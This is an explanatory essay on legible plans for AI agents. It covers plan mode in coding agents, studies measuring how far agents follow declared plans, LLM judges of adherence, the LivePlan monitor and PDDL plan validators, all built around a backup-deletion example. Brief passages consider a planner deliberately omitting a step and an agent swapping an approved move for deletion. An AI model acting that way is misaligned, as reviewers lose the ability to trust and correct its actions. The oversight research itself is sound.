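# Legible plans: what people can learn from an AI system's plan before it acts

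## What a plan is and what its reviewer needs to know

A legible plan is an account of what an AI system is about to do that a person can read and understand before the system acts. Legible plans matter most for AI agents. An agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and that checks the result of each action before choosing the next. A chatbot's mistake is only text until someone acts on it, but an agent may have deleted something before anyone sees its mistake. Asking for the plan first gives people a chance to object while the mistake is still easy to prevent.

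Programmers already work this way. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In this mode the model reads files, explores and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits until the user approves. *Plan Mode*, from xAI, recommends a similar mode in that company's coding agent when the requirements are unclear or the change is big, and advises users to skip it for renames and obvious bug fixes.

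A plan is written before the agent acts and describes the steps it intends to take towards a goal. The planner is the part of the system that writes the plan, and the executor is the part that carries it out. One model may do both. The reviewer is the person or program that reads the plan and approves, changes or rejects it. The trajectory is the record of the actions the agent took and what it observed, which an investigator can compare with the plan afterwards.

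In research on AI agents, a plan may be written by developers or by the model. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for an ordered sequence of steps that developers write into a coding agent's standing instructions: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, validate the patch. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studies plans that the model writes after reading the task. Reviewers mostly see plans written by the model, and it is less obvious what the text of those plans is evidence of.

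### The backup folders

Suppose a company drive holds 40 backup folders. Thirty of them are more than 90 days old. One of those thirty, ledger-2019, is the only copy of accounts that the company must keep. Somebody tells an agent to free space on the drive, and the agent answers with a plan:

1. Find the old backups.
2. Remove them.
3. Report the space freed.

If the executor takes "old" to mean more than 90 days and "remove" to mean delete, this plan will delete the ledger along with 29 other folders, and the loss will appear in the final report as space gained. A reviewer in a hurry would still approve the plan, because the steps come in a sensible order and each line is hard to object to.

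This can happen without anyone being careless or malicious. The agent may not know that ledger-2019 is special. The reviewer may know that the company has to keep its 2019 accounts, but not that they are in a backup folder. Together they know enough to spot the problem, but the three-line plan doesn't combine what they know.

### Forecast, commitment or instruction

What the reviewer may conclude from those lines depends on what kind of statement they are. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined prediction broadly to include estimates of the future, expressions of intention and orders, since all of them describe something that is to happen. She distinguished expressions of intention from estimates by how a speaker would justify them. Someone who estimates that it will rain offers evidence that it will, while someone who intends to go out offers a reason for going.

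Her best-known illustration is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the detective's list does not match the basket, he has to correct the list, whereas if the shopper's list does not match, the mistake is in the shopping. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

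If the reviewer takes the backup plan as a forecast, like the detective's list written in advance, they can judge how likely the three steps are from the system's record. If its earlier plans mostly came true, this one probably will too. A forecast doesn't have to come from the agent, and a program that had watched the agent clear a hundred drives might well write a better one. The plan doesn't mention touching the ten newer folders, but that is only weak evidence that the agent will leave them alone, unless the reviewer has some reason to think the forecast is complete.

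A commitment gives the reviewer something to hold the agent to. If the agent deletes a folder from last week, the fault is in the action rather than the plan. Anscombe pointed out that an expression of intention can prove false because the speaker was lying or because the speaker did not carry it out, and a reviewer who has only the text cannot tell beforehand which to worry about. Reputation, contracts and shame give promises between people their force. An agent probably has none of these in a useful sense, so its commitment is worth about as much as the mechanism behind it, such as a program that halts execution when an action departs from the plan or a company that pays for the damage. Without such a mechanism, the reviewer can treat the plan only as a forecast of what the agent will do.

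The plan may also be an instruction to the executor. The reviewer then learns what the executor has to work from, but how far the plan determines the outcome depends on the executor. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) made this point about the planning systems of its day by contrasting two views of plans. On what it called the plan-as-program view, the executor mechanically performs each basic action in the plan and returns control to the planner when it runs into trouble. On the plan-as-communication view, the executor uses the plan much as a person uses directions from a friend. It has to work out what the words mean where it is, and the plan is one of several resources it uses to decide what to do next.

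Agre and Chapman favoured the second view, partly because no planner could spell out every detail of a realistic task, and partly because a mechanical executor has no good way to match the words of a plan to the things in front of it. They remarked that the matching would be easy if every object carried a bar code. The backups don't, so something has to decide which folders "the old backups" are.

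A mechanical executor, though, makes a plan easier to review. If the plan is a script that deletes thirty named folders, and the computer runs it unchanged, anyone who reads the names knows what will be deleted. A plan given to a language model works as communication instead. Liu and colleagues describe the plans in agents' instructions as "only advisory and without enforcement", because the model picks each action from its current context, which fills up with error messages and file contents as the work goes on. Oota and colleagues likewise found that trajectories often don't preserve the structure of the model's declared plan.

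Anscombe raised a puzzle about a man who directs a project without seeing it. He seems to know what his workers are doing, yet it is hard to say in what sense he knows it if they do not carry out his orders. A planner is in a similar position, and a reviewer who has read only the plan is one step further from the work.

A real plan can play more than one of these roles. When Claude Code presents a plan, the text can be read as a forecast or a commitment. The user can then edit it in a text editor, and the changed lines become the user's instructions, not the agent's forecast. Approving the plan also switches the session's permission mode, which governs later actions whether or not the plan listed them. The user chooses between checking each edit and using auto mode, where a second model screens actions before they run. By default, that model blocks the irreversible destruction of files that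 existed before the session. This might well save the ledger, but the protection would come from the screening and not from the plan.

### Drexler's case for plans in the open

A system could plan entirely inside a neural network and never produce anything for a reviewer to read. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that a different design avoids this. He criticises the picture of advanced AI as a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans are "possibly uninterpretable and in effect secret". He recommends instead that generative models propose many plans, independent critics help select among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, with budgets and schedules.

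The claim about legibility follows from this division of labour. If the planner and the executor are separate components, the plan has to pass from one to the other, so it must exist outside both. It must also specify actions, because the executor has to act on it. People can get hold of such a plan, which is not a pattern of activations (the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it runs). Drexler writes that plans of this sort "(with caveats) may also be interpretable by humans", and adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection.

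The caveat matters because a program may be able to act on a message that a person can't follow, such as ten thousand lines of machine code. Drexler granted in a forum comment that putting content in the form of human language does not guarantee that people can interpret it, and he saw strong advantages in letting models exchange vectors instead of words. He was willing to accept opaque communication among the models that draft and test proposals, but he wanted the proposal itself to be clear, since it has to end in concrete actions. He thought evaluators should favour proposals whose explanations survive scrutiny.

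One commenter on the post argued that any sensible single agent would also write out its plans, so the open agency has no advantage there. The commenter thought a written plan was far from enough in either design. Engineers should also, in the commenter's view, examine the model's activations from when it generated the plan, for evidence that the plan is not deceptive.

The commenter's first point has held up. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude does the exploring, the planning and the editing. Drexler's argument is weaker for a system like that, because the model starts executing with both the plan and whatever it read while exploring. Anthropic offers an optional setting that lets the user clear the planning context when they approve the plan. Claude then has to rely much more on the written plan, which is closer to what Drexler described.

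Whether the reviewer also needs to see inside the model depends on what is wrong with the plan. The agent in the backup example hides nothing. It does not know what ledger-2019 is, so a perfect reading of its activations would reveal no deception. A reviewer who learned which folders the agent was about to delete could save the ledger without knowing the agent's motives. But if a planner left out a step on purpose, the reviewer could not recover it by reading the plan more carefully, and in that case the commenter is right.

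### Some facts and not every detail

Even an honest and readable plan can give its reviewer too much information. A full listing of the thirty folders might run to hundreds of thousands of files, and the reviewer may have no good reason to see the accounts inside ledger-2019. Privacy researchers have studied arrangements that give the right person only the facts they need.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask et al., 2020) describes the copy problem, which is that people who share information can no longer control how the recipient uses it. Bundling makes this worse, because sharing one fact tends to reveal others. A customer who shows a driver's licence to prove her age also shows her name and address. Structured transparency means arranging who should know what, when, and what they may do with it. Some such arrangements are old. A secret ballot lets the public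 learn who won without learning how each person voted. A bomb-sniffing dog lets a guard learn whether a suitcase holds explosives without seeing the clothes inside.

In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) describes controls that can be combined, including redaction, limits on the number of queries, filters on what an investigator may ask, and software that searches rich data inside a secure boundary and releases only specific findings. In one of his examples, from arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to expose the contents of their missile silos to satellites, so that each could confirm the other's compliance while both kept their remaining secrets.

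Both works are mainly about information that somebody might misuse. A plan's reviewer is more often short of attention than untrustworthy, so the idea applies only loosely, but it is still useful to ask which facts this person needs for this decision. For the backups, the reviewer needs to know which folders the system will delete and whether any of them holds the only copy of something. Drexler's secure boundary suggests a way to find out. A checking program with access to the whole drive could compare the folders and report only that ledger-2019 has no second copy, without showing anyone the accounts. The reviewer, who knows that the company must keep those accounts, can then object to the deletion.

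The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the facts in advance. A reviewer who had thought to ask about sole copies probably wouldn't have approved the three-line plan. Leaving the choice to the planner is worse, because it will leave out whatever it doesn't think to consider, which in this example includes the ledger.

### Four questions for any plan

An agent's plan may be a paragraph of prose, text in a formal planning language, a program, a list of annotated steps, or a preview of the changes an action would make. Four questions apply to all of these forms, and the three-line plan shows why each one is needed.

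1. Does execution match the plan? The general term for this is correspondence; Liu and colleagues measure it as plan compliance, Oota and colleagues as plan adherence. A good match is no proof of a good plan, since an executor could follow all three lines faithfully and destroy the ledger.
2. Does the plan contain enough? Completeness is how much of what matters in execution the plan settles in advance. These lines leave open which folders count as old, and no finite plan closes every gap of that kind.
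3. Does the reviewer read the plan as the planner meant it? A reviewer may take "remove" to mean moving the folders to cheaper storage, while the executor deletes them.
4. Do reviewers find the plan's faults? Someone could have an accurate and unambiguous list of all thirty folders, with ledger-2019 on the nineteenth line, and approve it anyway.

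## Whether agents do what their plans say

Measuring correspondence, the match between plan and execution, requires the plan, the trajectory and a rule for matching actions to steps. For the three-line backup plan, the rule is the hard part. If the agent lists the folders, deletes one as a trial and then goes back to checking dates, whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the agent had finished "find the old backups" before the trial deletion.

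The meaning of a mismatch also depends on who wrote the plan. An agent that departs from its developers' plan has failed to follow an instruction, whereas one that departs from its own plan has either predicted its behaviour badly or changed course. Reviewers mostly depend on the agent's predictions of its own behaviour, but the evidence about supplied plans is clearer because researchers can alter those plans and see how the agent's behaviour changes.

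### Plans that developers supply

Liu and colleagues studied SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and run code to fix reported bugs. Its standing instructions contain a four-phase plan: navigation (find the relevant code), reproduction (write a test that fails because of the bug), patch and validation. They ran it with four models, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, under eight versions of the plan, and collected 21,120 trajectories. The main experiments used 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check whether a fix works.

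Software sorted every action into a phase. It counted opening a file as navigation. It counted writing a new test as reproduction if this happened before the first edit to the application's code, and as validation if it happened afterwards. Two people labelled a sample of 320 actions without seeing the software's labels, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the software's. Bug fixing has unusually well-marked stages, so actions in other kinds of work may be harder to sort.

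Each run then gets three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run at least once.
- Order depends on when each phase first appears. Take the longest sequence of phases whose first appearances come in the planned order, and divide its length by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls below 1 when the agent does something of a kind that the plan doesn't contain.

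The overall compliance score is the geometric mean of the three scores, the cube root of their product. It reaches 1 only if the agent performs every phase, in order, and nothing else.

In one run that didn't fix its bug, the agent began reproduction at step 1, started navigating at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. All four phases are present, so coverage is 1. Navigation is out of place but the other three phases are in the planned order, so order is 3/4. There are no foreign phases, so the score is the cube root of 1 × 3/4 × 1, or about 0.91. In another run that didn't fix its bug, the agent went straight from navigation to a patch and submitted it. Coverage is 1/2, and order is also 1/2 because the longest ordered sequence has two of a possible four phases, so the score is about 0.63.

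| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases, in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four phases, starting with reproduction | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigation and patch only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| All four in order, plus the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.93 |

The last row is a run that many programmers would prefer to the first, and it loses points for the extra testing.

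The backup plan shows the same weakness. If its three phases are finding, removing and reporting, an agent that finds the thirty old folders, deletes them all, including the ledger, and reports the space gained scores a perfect 1. An agent that deletes all forty folders also scores 1, because deleting a newer folder still counts as removing. If the agent checks whether any folder is the only copy before deleting anything, it adds a fourth kind of action, and its score drops to about 0.91. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal about the process, not as something to maximise.

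How closely the agents followed the standard plan depended on the model. Devstral-small kept the plan's phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 almost never did anything outside the plan (fidelity 0.99) but often left phases out. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones.

For three of the models, runs that fixed the bug followed their plans more closely than runs that didn't, though the difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-5 mini, the failed runs followed their plans slightly more closely, presumably because hard bugs made it both follow the plan and fail. We can't tell from these correlations whether following the plan helps.

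### Changing the plan

Altering the plan gives better evidence. When Liu and colleagues deleted it, all four models fixed fewer bugs, but the agents still followed much of the missing plan. Devstral-small mostly went on navigating the code, reproducing the bug, patching it and validating the patch. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction, and the DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. The models had evidently learned ways of fixing bugs in training and used them when they had no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose habits resemble the plan, fixed only slightly fewer bugs without it. DeepSeek-R1 fixed far fewer, although it had followed the plan least when it had one.

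The models fixed some bugs only without the plan. To allow for chance, the researchers counted only bugs where repeated runs under the standard plan gave the same result, and found between 4 and 16 such bugs per model. Typically, the model followed the plan by writing a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was wrong and the model then spent the run trying to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly because it had seen the fix during training.

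Agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced bugs, but less consistently than when they had no plan, and their success rates fell notably. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, the phase in which it catches its own bad patches. DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation anyway, did only slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to interpret because in 349 runs without the reproduction phase it issued malformed commands until the run ended.

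So leaving a step out of a plan seems to work as a mild instruction to skip it. If that carries over to other tasks, the three-line backup plan could make an agent less likely to look for sole copies than if it had no plan.

Adding steps helped little. The researchers inserted a step at the start and end to run the project's existing tests. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran these tests, and their results barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, probably because the long test output distracted it from finding the bug. Asking for a closing summary made almost no difference except to DeepSeek-R1, which again broke down and issued malformed commands.

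When the researchers changed the instructions to put the patch before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch and fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, but the gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for variation between runs.

Reinserting the plan every five steps was the only change that consistently helped, raising success across the models. It raised compliance with the plan only for DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders may work mainly by refocusing the models on the task rather than making them follow the plan's phases.

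### Plans that agents write for themselves

Oota and colleagues had a model choose a style of plan, write a plan for the task and pass it to a generic executor. The executor was the same model in the usual loop of reading the latest result and choosing the next action. It could see the plan but didn't have to follow it. A rule-based checker then matched the declared steps to the actions. A run passed if every step the checker could score happened in the declared order, even with extra actions in between.

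They tested three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four sets of tasks. ALFWorld has household chores in a simulated home, Mind2Web and WebArena have tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified has the bug reports described above. The table gives the percentage of runs that kept the declared order, from the worst of the three models to the best.

| Tasks | All plans | 3 steps or fewer | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
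|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 53.3–91.7 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 62.4–73.3 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 33.3–47.9 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 | 0–3.6 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 65.9–84.5 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 | 5.4–32.5 |

The results range from Gemma's 12.1% on bug fixing to DeepSeek's 67.9% on WebArena. Longer plans nearly always do worse, although some of the cells for long plans contain few runs.

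Part of that fall comes from length alone, because one missing or misplaced step fails the whole run and a long plan has more steps that can go wrong. If every step had an independent 85% chance of happening in its planned position, a three-step plan would be carried out in full 61% of the time and a ten-step plan 20%. The actual fall on ALFWorld is steeper, with hardly any plan of eight steps or more carried out in full.

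The checker's verdicts are also debatable. In one ALFWorld run, the plan was to carry two pillows to the sofa one at a time. The agent reached for both, put one on the sofa and went back for the other. Two people independently judged 100 such runs and agreed on 71. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.35 against each other, and the checker scored 0.31 and 0.34 against them. So the checker agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, which is not very well. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing short plans with long ones than as exact rates.

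The three-line backup plan is the kind that agents follow most often, partly because it commits them to so little. A plan that named thirty deletions would tell a reviewer far more, but it would also give the agent thirty chances to depart from it.

### Making the program keep the order

Oota and colleagues also built executors in which ordinary code, not the model, decides which step comes next. One works through a fixed list of steps. Another takes one step at a time and may rewrite the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical executor assigns subgoals to separate workers. A search executor writes up to four alternative plans, runs each in a fresh copy of the environment and has a judging model pick the best result. These executors keep to the declared structure by design, which makes the plan partly a program, although a model still chooses the actions within each step.

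An agent can follow its plan in order and still not finish it. On SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 24 actions, the fixed-list executor running DeepSeek planned an average of 4.8 steps and completed 1.4. It finished the whole plan in 1% of tasks. The hierarchical executor did worse. A reviewer who approves a plan to copy the backups elsewhere and then delete the originals would want to know that the agent might stop halfway. How much that matters depends on the order of the steps.

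Success rates did rise. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek went from 48% with the generic executor to 92% when the search executor, the best of the four on those tasks, ran every task. When the model's own choice of plan style decided which executor ran, the figure was 72%. On WebArena, the same model's choices gave 46%, against 47% for the generic executor. The search executor also needs a world that it can reset. That is easy in a simulated kitchen, but an agent can't delete the ledger on a live drive to see what happens and then start again.

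These experiments also bear on whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its choices. Oota and colleagues compared the plan styles that models chose with the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. The real choices did not do reliably better in any of the ten combinations of model and task set, so a model that seems to pick a style to suit the task may mostly be expressing a standing preference. Letting the model reason at length first changed its preferences without consistently improving the results. The experiment in which Liu and colleagues deleted the plan points the same way, since an agent that still acts according to a plan after it is deleted probably wasn't relying on it, or not on it alone, when it was there. Both tests are indirect, because they change the text or the choice and observe the outcome. They can show that a written plan isn't the whole cause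 of what an agent does, but not what the other causes are.

### Language models as judges of adherence

Rule-based checkers need someone to write rules for each kind of task. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as judges instead. Its Goal-Plan-Action framework gives each aspect of an agent's work its own judge, with a prompt written for that aspect. One judge scores whether the result met the goal, another whether the plan was good, and another whether the actions followed the plan.

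The adherence judge reads the whole trajectory, finds the plan and any later revisions, lists the departures and gives a score from 0 to 3. A 3 requires the agent to complete every step in order, unless it gives explicit reasons for skipping or reordering any. A 0 means the agent dropped or replaced several steps and made no real attempt to explain why. Under the rubric, the judge does not penalize departures that the agent justifies by pointing to unforeseen external factors. If the agent revised its plan, the judge scores what follows against the revision.

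That leniency makes sense for a developer hunting bugs, but less so for a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer approves a plan to move old backups to cheaper storage. The agent finds the storage full, explains this, writes a new plan to delete the folders instead, and follows it exactly. Under the rubric, the agent could earn full marks even though the reviewer approved only the move. The judge also relies on the agent's own explanations, which can leave things out.

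Jia and colleagues tested the judges on 59 trajectories from a research agent, in which human annotators had marked 281 errors, 65 of them adherence errors. The adherence judge caught 89% of those 65. Only 52% of its flags matched an error the annotators had marked, although the researchers think some of the others were real errors the annotators had missed. For the most serious errors, the judge caught 92%, and 75% of its flags matched. Its scores agreed with a person's 86% of the time when the two middle scores were counted as one, and they were similar across repeated runs on the same trajectories (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

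The paper's headline figure of 95% is the share of errors of any kind that all the judges caught together, so readers can learn little about adherence from it. Someone who used the adherence judge as an alarm would catch most departures from the plan, but would spend about half their time on flags that nobody else had raised. That could be worthwhile if flags are quick to check.

A similar judge is much less useful for predicting whether a plan will work. Oota and colleagues had a judge score ALFWorld plans using only the goal, the available tools and the text of the plan. The scores barely correlated with whether the agent then succeeded, with no correlation above 0.18.

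### Adaptation and drift

Departing from the plan is often a fault, and all these measures count it as one. But an agent learns things as it works that the planner could not have known. If the agent had found a note in ledger-2019 reading "only copy, do not delete", a reviewer would want it to depart from the plan at once.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, tried to build this distinction into a monitor. Their system, LivePlan, checks each action a programming agent proposes before the action runs. It blocks the action and sends back advice if the agent is stuck in a loop, is about to patch code before locating the bug, or is about to submit a patch without validating it. If the agent has only spent more than seven steps in a row on one phase, the monitor adds advice but lets it continue, because a hard bug may need a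 long search. After five refusals in a row, the monitor lets the action through.

On the Python bugs in SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, LivePlan raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 21.8% to 34.1% and that of a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, from 52.5% to 58.0%. Enforcing the plan alone accounted for little of this gain. When the researchers replaced the tailored advice, written by a stronger model, with stock messages, DeepSeek-V3 reached only 25.0%. Compliance also rose, mainly through coverage and order. Fidelity sometimes fell in successful runs because the advice led agents to run tests that weren't in the plan.

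The same paper describes an agent that failed because it followed its plan. The paper compares LivePlan with SAGE, an earlier method in which a stronger model reads a finished run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. For one bug, the new plan directed the agent to a file that didn't exist. The agent had fixed this bug without help, but with the new plan it spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch. Overall, SAGE lowered the success rate of two of the three models. Weaker models often couldn't tell that the detailed instructions were wrong, and followed them.

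An agent's reasons for departing from its plan don't always show whether the departure was a good one. In another of the LivePlan runs, the adviser correctly identified all five changes needed to fix a bug. The agent followed part of the advice, but later wrongly decided that one of its correct edits was a mistake, undid it and submitted an incomplete patch. In its written reasoning, this would have looked like sensible adaptation.

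A reviewer could instead judge a departure from the plan by its consequences. An unplanned look at a folder's contents takes a few seconds, while an unplanned deletion may be permanent. None of the measures here weighs departures this way, so a harmless detour and a disastrous one can receive the same penalty. I expect that weighting to matter more than the total score to someone approving actions on a live system.

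Measures that count phases also miss mistakes about targets. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a planned step from taking the planned action on the wrong object. Suppose a better plan lists 29 folders to delete, leaving out ledger-2019, and the agent deletes ledger-2019 in place of one of them. The compliance score is still 1 because every phase is present and in order. A checker that compared the folder names in the plan with those of the deleted folders would catch the error. With the original three-line plan, that checker would miss it too, because ledger-2019 is one of the old backups.

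## Formal planning languages and the checks they allow

A program could prevent the loss of ledger-2019 if it had a plan it could interpret without guessing and a rule against deleting the only copy of anything. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, write such plans and rules in formal languages. Once someone has defined what each action requires and changes, a simple program can work out the result of a list of actions.

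### Facts, actions and goals

Most of these languages descend from STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) summarise STRIPS in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. In their summary, a state of the world is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the initial state to one where the goal facts hold.

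The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the predicates and the actions. A predicate is a statement with a blank, such as `(old ?f)`, which becomes a fact when a particular folder fills the blank. The problem file lists the actual objects, the goal and the facts that hold at the start. McDermott's maxim was "physics, not advice". In *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long (2011) took this to mean that a domain should describe how the world behaves and leave the search for a solution to the planner.

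A domain file for the backup drive could look like this:

```
(define (domain backups)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types folder)
  (:predicates (on-drive ?f - folder)
               (old ?f - folder)
               (removed ?f - folder))
  (:action remove
    :parameters (?f - folder)
    :precondition (and (on-drive ?f) (old ?f))
    :effect (and (removed ?f)
                 (not (on-drive ?f)))))
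```

The problem file names the forty folders and lists forty `on-drive` facts and thirty `old` facts. Its goal is thirty `removed` facts, including `(removed ledger-2019)`. PDDL treats anything missing from the initial list as false, so the author has to list every fact that is true at the start. The plan has thirty lines, one removal each, with `(remove ledger-2019)` on line 19. The prose plan didn't specify which folders count as old, but the problem file's author has decided this for each one.

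### What a validator does

A planner finds plans, and a validator checks them, whoever wrote them. The best-known validator is VAL, which its developers built for the 2002 International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, define the check precisely. For a plan without timing, it goes like this:

1. Read the domain, the problem and the plan, and confirm that every action and object in the plan exists and has the right type.
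2. Take the initial facts as the current state.
3. Look up the next action's preconditions in the current state. If one is missing, the plan fails at this step.
4. Otherwise, delete the facts that the action makes false and add those it makes true.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the plan runs out, then check that every goal fact is in the final state.

If *s* is the current set of facts, an action changes it to (*s* − del) ∪ add, where del and add are the facts the action deletes and adds. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) calls a plan executable if every action's preconditions hold when that action is reached, and valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal.

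The backup plan starts from a state of seventy facts. Each removal deletes one `on-drive` fact and adds one `removed` fact. At line 19 the validator finds `(on-drive ledger-2019)` and `(old ledger-2019)` in the state, so it allows this removal as it does the others. After line 30 all thirty goal facts hold, so the plan is valid even though it destroys the ledger.

Suppose the domain's author adds a precondition to `remove`, `(has-copy ?f)`, meaning that another copy of the folder exists. The problem file lists this fact for every old folder except `ledger-2019`, 29 in all. The validator rejects the plan at the nineteenth removal. *SCOPE* (2026), which uses a validator of this kind to correct plans, describes the output as the number of the failing action, the missing facts and the goals still unmet. Here the missing fact is `(has-copy ledger-2019)`, which is what the reviewer of the prose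 plan needed to know. VAL can also give advice on repairing a plan, and its developers were using this feature in a space operations project where people wrote the plans. An obvious repair here is to copy the ledger somewhere else before line 19, if the domain has an action for copying.

The plan and the drive were the same both times, and only the domain file changed. So when a validator accepts a plan, the reviewer learns that the plan would work in the world the two files describe.

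*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) describes a validator with machine-checked proofs that its checking procedure matches a mathematical definition of PDDL. In tests, it never took more than a second and agreed with the existing validator VAL on every case, which is good evidence that VAL applies the rules of PDDL correctly. But neither validator can detect errors in the domain file, such as wrong rules for deleting backups.

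Missing effects can be harder to spot than missing preconditions. Suppose two of the old folders, photos-a and photos-b, are each other's only copies, so both have a `has-copy` fact. The plan removes photos-a on line 4 and photos-b on line 7. The validator accepts both removals because nothing in `remove` makes `(has-copy photos-b)` false when photos-a is removed. The author would have to record which folder is a copy of which and require the other copy to exist at the time of removal. The validator would then reject line 7.

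### Names that only people understand

A person reading `(old ledger-2019)` thinks of dates, but the validator only matches symbols. If somebody replaced `old` with `q7` throughout both files, every verdict would stay the same. Naming the predicate `safe-to-delete` might reassure a reviewer, but the validator would still check only that the folder is on the author's list.

Language models do depend on the names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave a model block-stacking problems and renamed more and more of the predicates, without changing the problems or their shortest solutions. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with all predicates renamed. The model never refused a problem, but it produced more malformed and impossible actions as more predicates were renamed. A model that reads a domain file will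 therefore tend to take a misleading name at face value, as a person might.

### Accounting for space and time

Plain STRIPS represents only facts that are true or false. Fox and Long added numbers and durations to PDDL for the 2002 competition and called the result PDDL 2.1.

With numbers, the domain can give each folder a size and track free space, which `remove` increases by the folder's size. The goal can then specify how much space the user wants. If the drive is full, each old folder holds 20 GB and the user needs 500 GB, deleting 25 of the thirty folders is enough, so a valid plan can keep ledger-2019. The earlier goal ruled this out because it required deleting all thirty folders, though the user had asked only for space.

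The problem file can also state a metric, a quantity for comparing plans, such as the amount of data deleted. Changing the metric can change which plan is best for the same starting point and goal, although planners can ignore the metric while they search. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, describe reports from VAL that graph each changing quantity over the plan and draw a timeline of the actions. A reviewer could see from such a graph that the plan passes the 500 GB mark at line 25 and keeps deleting.

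An action with a duration can have conditions at its start, conditions at its end, and invariants, which must hold throughout. Suppose a plan starts copying the ledger to an external disk, which takes 200 seconds, but ejects the disk after 150 seconds. If the domain required a connected disk only at the start, the validator VAL would accept this plan. If the connection is an invariant, VAL checks it again after every action during the copying, and the plan fails at the ejection. Howey and colleagues extended VAL to quantities that change continuously, such as a battery's charge, as long as the equations are simple enough to solve reliably.

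These accounts also depend on the domain being accurate. Some storage systems keep only one copy of identical data, so deleting one of two identical folders frees almost no space. A domain without that rule would wrongly show the plan freeing 20 GB.

### Plans with a hierarchy

Hierarchical task networks, or HTNs, show what each action in a plan is for, which a list of thirty removals doesn't. The planner starts from a high-level task and applies methods, which are recipes for breaking a task into smaller ones, until only basic actions remain. A task may have several methods. For example, an agent can get to another floor by climbing the stairs or taking the lift.

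For the backups, the top task could be to free space, which breaks down into disposing of each old folder. One method for disposing of a folder applies when a copy exists and simply removes it. Another copies the folder to an archive and checks the copy before removing the original. The record of which method the planner used for which task is called a decomposition tree:

```
free-space
  dispose backup-01      [method: delete-directly]
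    remove backup-01
  ...
  dispose ledger-2019    [method: archive-first]
    copy ledger-2019
    check-copy ledger-2019
    remove ledger-2019
```

The tree is useful as an audit trail. If the ledger goes missing, an investigator can trace its removal to the method that called for it and see whether the planner chose the wrong method or somebody wrote a bad one. Before execution, a reviewer who knows about the accounts could look for ledger-2019 and object if the method beside it were `delete-directly`. A reviewer might also read only the upper levels, but then they wouldn't see which method the planner chose.

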